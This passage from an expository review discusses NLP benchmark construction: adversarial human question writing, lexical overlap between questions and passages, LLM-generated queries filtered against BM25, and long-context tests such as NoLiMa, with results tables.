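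The questions were also harder for people, and this difficulty increased with the strength of the model. The group counted a question as answerable if at least one of three other workers gave a matching answer, and up to 17% of questions failed this test. The human scores in the table are for the questions that passed. The project cost about $27,000, or 75 cents per question.

Some of the difficulty of questions written against a model is specific to that copy of the model. The original BERT got all the questions written against it wrong because workers kept only the ones it missed. When Bartolo and colleagues retrained BERT on the same data with a different random initialization, it answered 19.7% of the development questions exactly right. They suggest having workers write questions against several models at once.

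Training on the new questions had mixed effects. The table shows RoBERTa's F1 after training on 10,000 questions of each type.

| Trained on | SQuAD | Natural Questions | Questions written against RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 82.8 | 62.8 | 22.1 |
| Questions written against BiDAF | 80.0 | 66.9 | 39.9 |
| Questions written against BERT | 75.1 | 63.6 | 38.8 |
| Questions written against RoBERTa | 72.1 | 61.6 | 41.0 |

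Questions written against the weak BiDAF model seem to be the best training data here. Training on them lowered RoBERTa's score on SQuAD only slightly and raised its scores on the other two tests. When people wrote questions against a stronger model, the questions became less like ordinary ones, and scores on SQuAD and Natural Questions fell.

### A randomised comparison

*Beat the AI* added a model to SQuAD's question-writing task, but it also screened workers differently and paid them more. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) removed such differences by assigning workers at random to three groups. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool ELECTRA, and the third wrote questions without a model. All three saw the same passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article, and got 75 cents for five questions.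 The first two groups also earned 15 cents for every question that fooled the model. The project took seven months and cost about $50,000.

The researchers then built several training sets from these questions. The table shows RoBERTa's exact-match score after training on three of them, each with about 11,300 questions. The "fooled BERT" questions are those that BERT answered incorrectly. The "tried to fool BERT" questions are a random sample of all the questions that group wrote. DROP is a 2019 dataset whose questions often require counting or arithmetic, and its workers also had to write questions that BiDAF answered incorrectly.

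| Test questions | Fooled BERT | Tried to fool BERT | No model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beat the AI*, against RoBERTa | 21.9 | 21.3 | 12.8 |
| DROP | 34.1 | 38.1 | 24.4 |
| Natural Questions | 41.6 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| SQuAD | 60.0 | 65.4 | 66.4 |
| NewsQA | 33.8 | 39.5 | 44.0 |
| TriviaQA | 37.0 | 43.3 | 47.0 |

Training on questions that had fooled BERT raised RoBERTa's scores on the two datasets whose writers had also worked against a model, and lowered them on the other four. BERT trained on questions that had fooled it scored 3 to 14 points lower in exact match on all twelve outside datasets than BERT trained on questions written without a model. Kaushik and colleagues concluded that having writers try to fool a model has no clear benefit for models that will be used on different kinds of data.

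That conclusion applies more to the successful questions than to the method as a whole. The random sample is a fairer test because its questions weren't chosen by their outcome. After training on it, RoBERTa lost at most 4.5 points on the tests in the table and gained 13.7 on DROP. Much of the harm therefore came from keeping only the successful questions.

The incentive also changed what people asked about. Among the development questions, 148 written without a model started with "when", compared with 50 that had fooled BERT. Workers probably learned to avoid dates because BERT was good at finding them. The questions that fooled BERT therefore gave models less training on a very common type of question. The study didn't measure lexical overlap, so it can't show whether a change in wording had a separate effect.

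### Word cues in newer datasets

Datasets designed to be harder than SQuAD still contained useful word cues. Schlegel, Valentino and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework for Evaluation of Machine Reading Comprehension Gold Standards*, took 50 questions from each of six datasets and marked the sentences needed to answer them. They trained a logistic regression to find these sentences from five simple features. These were the sentence's position and four measures of its overlap with the question, such as the number of shared words and whether a word from the question occurred in only one sentence.

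On a scale from 0 to 1, the F1 for finding the right sentences was 0.66 on DROP and 0.40 on MultiRC, a set of multiple-choice questions that require several sentences. It was 0.26 on both NewsQA and HotpotQA. HotpotQA questions combine facts from different articles. One describes a city only by its distance and direction from an air force station in Georgia, and asks for the city's population in 2010. Only the sentence with the answer contains "2010", although a reader seems to need one article to identify the city and another to find its population.

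These scores are hard to compare across datasets because the texts differ in length and the samples are small. They also don't measure how easy the questions are. DROP has the strongest cues, but 68% of its sampled questions require arithmetic, so a program that has found the right sentences must often still calculate the answer, whereas in SQuAD the answer is a span of the passage.

Schlegel and colleagues also checked the expected answers and called 32% of them debatable in their NewsQA sample and 34% in their sample of MS MARCO, which uses real questions from the Bing search engine. Often several phrases would have served equally well, or a more precise answer was available. The share in MultiRC was almost as high, at 28%, so these problems aren't limited to datasets that hide the text from question writers or use search queries.

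### Does a reading test need realistic questions?

One defence of SQuAD is that it was never meant to imitate a search engine. *TyDi QA* distinguishes between people who ask because they want to know something and people who ask to check what someone else knows or has understood. SQuAD's writers are in the second group, like a teacher setting a reading exercise. They can see the answer, so they can word the question to make only one answer right. Much of the disagreement over TyDi QA and Natural Questions arises because their question writers couldn't do this.

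*PolQA* makes the same distinction between questions for search systems and questions about a given passage. For example, "What day did the battle start?" is useless for testing a search system because it doesn't identify the battle, but it works well for someone who has the passage.

This is a sound reply to the complaint that SQuAD's questions are unrealistic, but a weaker one to the complaint about overlap. A teacher who copied most of a sentence into a question would also make the exercise easier than it looked. A reading test can have clear answers without this overlap. The workers for *Beat the AI* also had the passage in view, but they seldom wrote questions that closely matched the wording around the answer. Unlike SQuAD's workers, they had a reason to reword the passage, because they couldn't submit a question until the model had got it wrong.

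## Test questions written by language models (2021–2026)

Getting people to reword a passage is expensive. The questions for *Beat the AI* cost 75 cents each, about six times as much as SQuAD's. A language model can write questions far more cheaply, and several benchmarks from 2026 use one. But a model with a passage in its prompt may copy from it, as SQuAD's workers did. Early question generators trained on SQuAD copied even more than the workers. Questions from a newer model also share many words with their source, so some benchmark builders now filter and paraphrase the questions, then check how well BM25 performs on them.

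### The same task with a different writer

Researchers usually give a language model a passage and ask it to write a question that the passage answers. SQuAD's workers had the same task, and some of the likely causes of their copying also apply to models. A model has the text in view, and staying close to one of its sentences is the safest way to write a question that the passage answers. Names and technical terms carry over whoever writes the question. Fatigue and the limit of 48 seconds per question don't apply to models.

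Like SQuAD's workers, a language model writing a question knows the answer, while someone who is searching usually doesn't. *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation* (2026), a paper on imitating searches with language models, uses the term "answer-side intrusion" for material from the answer getting into the query.

One advantage of using a language model is that a program can easily check each question for copied wording, reject those that copy too much and ask for replacements. The Stanford group only reminded its workers to use their own words.

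### Generators trained on SQuAD

Shinoda and colleagues, who had split SQuAD's questions by overlap, also examined four question-writing programs trained on SQuAD. Each program had produced between 432,000 and 1.2 million questions. In all four cases, these questions skewed more towards high overlap than the SQuAD questions used for training, as measured by QCLO, the share of a question's words that also occur in the passage.

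The SQuAD question about other uses for the iPod, quoted earlier, has a QCLO of 0.29. For the same passage and answer, the generator SemanticQG produced the question "The iPod has been accepted as what kind of device?" Most of its wording comes from the passage, and its QCLO is 0.64.

The researchers suspect that the usual way of judging generators encouraged this. Developers compared each generated question with the human one using BLEU, a score for shared word sequences. SQuAD's workers often copied from the passage, so a generator that also copies will often produce the same words. SemanticQG's BLEU score was much higher for questions with high overlap, which fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since questions that copy the passage are also easier to predict.

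The researchers then trained BERT on SQuAD together with each set of generated questions. The table shows the resulting change in exact match on the test questions, in points. Low overlap again means a QCLO of 0.3 or less. The last row is for their synonym-replaced questions, described earlier.

| Added questions | BERT-base, low overlap | BERT-base, high overlap | BERT-large, low overlap | BERT-large, high overlap |
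|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarvestingQG | −1.60 | −0.07 | −0.94 | −1.75 |
| SemanticQG | +0.80 | +1.17 | −0.94 | −1.51 |
| InfoHCVAE | +2.59 | +0.28 | −1.93 | −1.31 |
| VQAG | +0.72 | +0.57 | −0.60 | −0.35 |
| Synonym replacement | +2.72 | −0.14 | +0.47 | −1.39 |

Shinoda and colleagues concluded that training on generated questions often hurts performance on low-overlap questions while helping on high-overlap ones. This is roughly right for BERT-base. Counting the development questions as well, training on questions from the four generators lowered its low-overlap score in four of eight cases and its high-overlap score in only two. For BERT-large, it lowered the low-overlap score in five of eight cases and the high-overlap score in all eight, so something other than overlap must have made these questions poor training data for the larger model.

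### Replacing shared words with synonyms

The synonym method doesn't need a question generator. A program swaps words for synonyms, skipping common words such as "the", and keeps a new question only if its overlap has fallen.

Adding the 70,000 synonym questions gave both models their best exact match on low-overlap questions, on both the development and the test set. The largest gain on the test set was 2.72 points, for BERT-base, but that set has only about 800 low-overlap questions, so the gain amounts to about 20 more correct answers. InfoHCVAE's questions raised the same score by 2.59 points despite their high overlap. Both facts weaken the case that lower overlap caused the gain, although the synonym method needed less than a tenth as many questions.

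The method lowered BERT-large's overall score, because the model gained only 0.47 points on low-overlap test questions and lost 1.39 on the much more common high-overlap ones. The method also needs human-written questions to start from, so it cannot produce questions for a new text.

All four generators were recurrent networks, an older design than current language models use. The results show what happens when a program learns from SQuAD how to write questions, but not how much a model copies after learning from a much wider range of text.

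### Overlap in questions from a newer model

*FormBench* (2026) is a search benchmark built from patents on formulations. Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote each query from a passage, and a search system has to find that passage. On average, 69% of a query's vocabulary also occurred in its source passage, with rare words counting for more, compared with 28% for a wrong passage chosen to be easily confused with the source. Shared words were therefore a strong clue to the specific source passage as well as to its topic.

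To see how much this helped, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite 1,500 of the queries in up to three rounds. The weighted overlap with the source fell from 0.687 to 0.264. BM25's score fell 77%, from 0.377 to 0.085, and its rank dropped from third to sixth. The neural search models' scores fell by between 43% and 52%. One of them scored only 10% higher than BM25 on the original queries, but 2.5 times as high on the rewritten ones.

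*FormBench* attributes the neural models' loss to a general effect of rewriting, which may arise because some of the new queries are vaguer, and BM25's additional loss to its dependence on exact words. If BM25 had lost only as much as the neural models, its score would have been about 0.18 to 0.21 instead of 0.085. The effect of overlap could be larger than this difference, because neural search models also use shared words, as the experiments with ORQA showed.

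We can't tell from the 69% figure whether Claude copies more than SQuAD's workers did, because the measure is weighted and patents contain many technical terms that are hard to replace. For a fair comparison, people and models would need to write questions about the same passages.

### Filtering the questions and checking them with BM25

Kuehlkamp, Moreira and Rund (2026), in *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?*, tried to remove copied wording before using their questions. They were comparing ways to divide long documents into chunks for dense retrieval, and copied wording could have distorted the results. One of their collections was 200 long Wikipedia articles, for which Gemma 4, an open model from Google, wrote the queries:

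1. A program selects the part of an article that should contain the answer, so the model can't choose an easy one.
2. Gemma writes a query about it. Some queries deliberately avoid names, for example by referring to "the commander".
3. A filter rejects the query if it shares any four-word sequence with the selected text, or if its ROUGE-L score against that text is above 0.35.
4. Gemma paraphrases the query, and the paraphrase has to pass the same filter.

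Of 2,306 queries, 1,945 survived, and the researchers kept 951 to balance the different types.

ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed:

ROUGE-L = 2 × (length of the sequence) / (words in the query + words in the selected text)

SQuAD's question about who went to Wittenberg to hear Luther speak would fail both tests. The question and its answer sentence have eight words each and share six in the same order, so their ROUGE-L is 12/16, or 0.75.

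The ROUGE-L limit is much weaker when the selected text is long. A ten-word query can't score above 0.35 against a text of 48 words or more, even if it copies all ten words from the text in order. Some queries were about whole sections, where the limit has practically no effect. The final queries typically scored 0.02 to 0.13, but these scores may be low partly because the texts were long.

The four-word rule doesn't depend on length, but it removes copied phrases rather than rare words. The question about the quarterback who was 38 would fail because it contains "in Super Bowl XXXIII". Reworded as "Which quarterback was 38 at Super Bowl XXXIII?", it would pass, but isf would still find the answer sentence from "38" and "XXXIII".

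A direct test of word matching is therefore more informative than the filter. Kuehlkamp and colleagues ran BM25 on the final queries, and it ranked a correct chunk first for 36.3% of them. They concluded that the benchmark is "not trivially lexical".

This check descends from the one the Maluuba team ran on SQuAD in 2016. Both use a simple formula that adds up weights for shared words and count how often the right text scores highest. The percentages aren't comparable, because isf chose among about five sentences on SQuAD, succeeding 79.4% of the time, while BM25 chose among thousands of chunks. BM25's 36.3% is therefore far above chance and still shows a good deal of useful overlap.

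The second collection, QASPER, contains questions that human readers asked about research papers on language processing. BM25 ranked a correct chunk first for 22.7% of them. Word matching therefore worked better on the machine-written queries, even after two rounds of filtering. Some of the difference may come from the collections. There were 1,508 papers to search, compared with 200 articles, and a question about a particular paper may not contain enough information to identify it among the others.

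*RATIO* (2026), a benchmark for searching scientific literature, also measures how many words a query shares with the sentences a system retrieves. In all 24 comparisons, a neural system retrieved sentences with less overlap after training on the task than before. For one type of query, its top ten results shared slightly fewer words with the query than the correct sentence did. The system evidently did not improve by learning to match words.

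### When word matching still wins

A good BM25 score can come from searches that depend on exact terms, not only from copying. Two studies from 2026 suggest that searches of company documents may be among these. Both use the benchmark from *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues, 2026), which is built around an invented technology company. Language models wrote its 500 questions and its roughly 500,000 documents, which include emails, chat messages and tickets.

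For each of 175 basic questions, a model was given one document and wrote a question that shared a moderate amount of its wording. For another 125, the instructions required roundabout phrasing with as few shared words as possible. A language model then answered the questions from the ten documents that each search method ranked highest. It answered 79.4% of the basic questions correctly with BM25 and 50.3% with dense retrieval. On the roundabout questions, the figures were 44.8% and 32.8%. Accuracy fell more with BM25, as one would expect, but remained higher than with dense retrieval, even though the roundabout questions were designed to favour dense retrieval.

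Sun and colleagues suggest that dense models, which train mostly on public text, have seen little of companies' internal vocabulary, such as project codenames. The labels are also less likely to favour BM25 than those in earlier datasets, because the researchers looked for missed answers with three search methods, not just a word-based one, and discarded questions whose labels needed correcting.

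Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *BM25 Wins at Scale*, used the same questions to study how search methods perform as a collection grows. Their score is the percentage of required facts in an answer, or zero if the answer is wrong overall. With 1,144 documents, BM25 scored 74.7 and dense retrieval 58.1. With all 511,959, they scored 50.5 and 29.9. An agent that searched the files with simple commands led narrowly on the smaller collection, with 77.4, but fell to 30.7 on the full one.

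The researchers paraphrased about 150 of the questions and repeated the test on two small collections to check whether BM25's lead depended on the questions' wording.

| Documents | Questions | BM25 | Dense retrieval | File-searching agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,144 | Original (all 500) | 74.7 | 58.1 | 77.4 |
| 1,144 | Paraphrased (about 150) | 63.9 | 51.8 | 73.3 |
| 2,254 | Original (all 500) | 71.4 | 55.7 | 75.4 |
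| 2,254 | Paraphrased (about 150) | 60.1 | 49.9 | 67.2 |

BM25's lead over dense retrieval shrank from about 16 points to between 10 and 12. The two sets of questions differ, so the comparison is rough, but most of the lead seems to have remained. The agent's lead over BM25 grew on both collections, possibly because an agent can try other search terms when the first ones fail. The researchers did not repeat the test on the full collection, where BM25's advantage over the agent was largest.

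Wang and colleagues attribute BM25's lead to the exact terms in company questions and to the many documents that resemble the right one but have the wrong version, date or decision. This is plausible, since a paraphrase can't replace a codename. But BM25's lead is weak evidence about real use because a model wrote the questions after reading the documents or exploring the collection, so they may contain exact terms that a real employee wouldn't remember. The documents are artificial too, and Sun and colleagues warn that quirks of machine-written text, such as company names based on "ACME", could give search systems unintended clues.

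Legal citations are better evidence that overlap can occur naturally. *Assessing the Performance Gap Between Lexical and Semantic Models for Information Retrieval* (2025) uses paragraphs from legal texts as queries to find the earlier paragraphs they cite. The citing paragraph often quotes or paraphrases the cited one. In one of the paper's examples, BM25 finds every cited paragraph in its top five results, while a dense model finds none. Like SQuAD's workers, the legal writers had seen the source, but they were writing for a real purpose, so a benchmark that removed this overlap would be less realistic.

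### Finding facts without shared words

NoLiMa, the test by Modarressi and colleagues on which GPT-4o did much worse with long texts than with short ones, is a variant of the needle-in-a-haystack test. Such tests place a relevant sentence (the needle) in irrelevant text (the haystack). In the ordinary version, about 90% of the question's words also occur in the needle, compared with 7% in NoLiMa.

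One needle is "Actually, Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House." The question is which character has been to Dresden, and answering it requires knowing that the opera house is there. A harder version replaces Dresden with the state of Saxony, so answering it also requires knowing that Dresden is in Saxony.

The researchers wrote 58 pairs of needles and questions and made the haystacks from short extracts of ten books. They removed sentences with words too similar to the question's key term and anything that could be mistaken for another answer. They placed each needle at 26 positions in five haystacks, which gives 7,540 tests for each text length.

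Each model's base score comes from texts of 250 to 1,000 tokens. It measures whether the model can make the connection at all, so a lower score on longer texts isn't simply due to missing knowledge. Of the 13 models in the main experiment, 11 scored less than half their base score at 32,000 tokens. The table shows accuracy in percent for some of these models and some newer ones that the researchers added later.

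| Model | Base score | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.3 | 89.2 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92.6 | 63.9 | 48.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.5 | 61.7 | 29.8 |
| GPT-4.1 (added later) | 97.0 | 87.5 | 79.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (added later) | 94.4 | 68.2 | 48.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (added later) | 90.1 | 49.0 | 24.5 |

GPT-4.1 accepts texts of up to a million tokens and improved on GPT-4o at 32,000, but its accuracy fell to 64.7% at 128,000. Gemini 2.5 Flash ran with its reasoning mode off, which may have lowered its score. In separate tests, models that reason step by step did better but still performed poorly beyond 16,000 tokens.

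Two further experiments help separate the effect of the missing shared words from that of length. Restoring literal matches between question and needle made models highly accurate again. Adding a sentence that repeated the question's key term, such as "There was an article about Dresden in the daily newspaper", instead reduced accuracy sharply. Unlike the sentences in Jia and Liang's AddSent test, this one contains no name that could serve as a wrong answer. It seems to reduce accuracy just by drawing the model's attention to the wrong place.

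Small models do much worse. In *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), Qwen3-4B, with about four billion parameters, scored 30.6% on NoLiMa at 4,000 tokens and 4.0% at 32,000. On a more conventional question-answering task, it scored 85.2% and 75.4% at the same lengths. The two tasks differ in more than their wording, but length alone clearly isn't enough to make the model fail. Adjusting how a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, represents word positions based on the question raised its NoLiMa score from 36.7% to 56.5% at 4,000 tokens and from 17.2% to 29.1% at 32,000.

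These results come from small models or from models released by mid-2025, so they are a poor guide to the best models of late 2026. Banerjee and colleagues tested some 2026 models on adapted NoLiMa items. They also added a version with a second sentence that contradicts common knowledge, so a model has to rely on the text it was given instead of what it learned in training.
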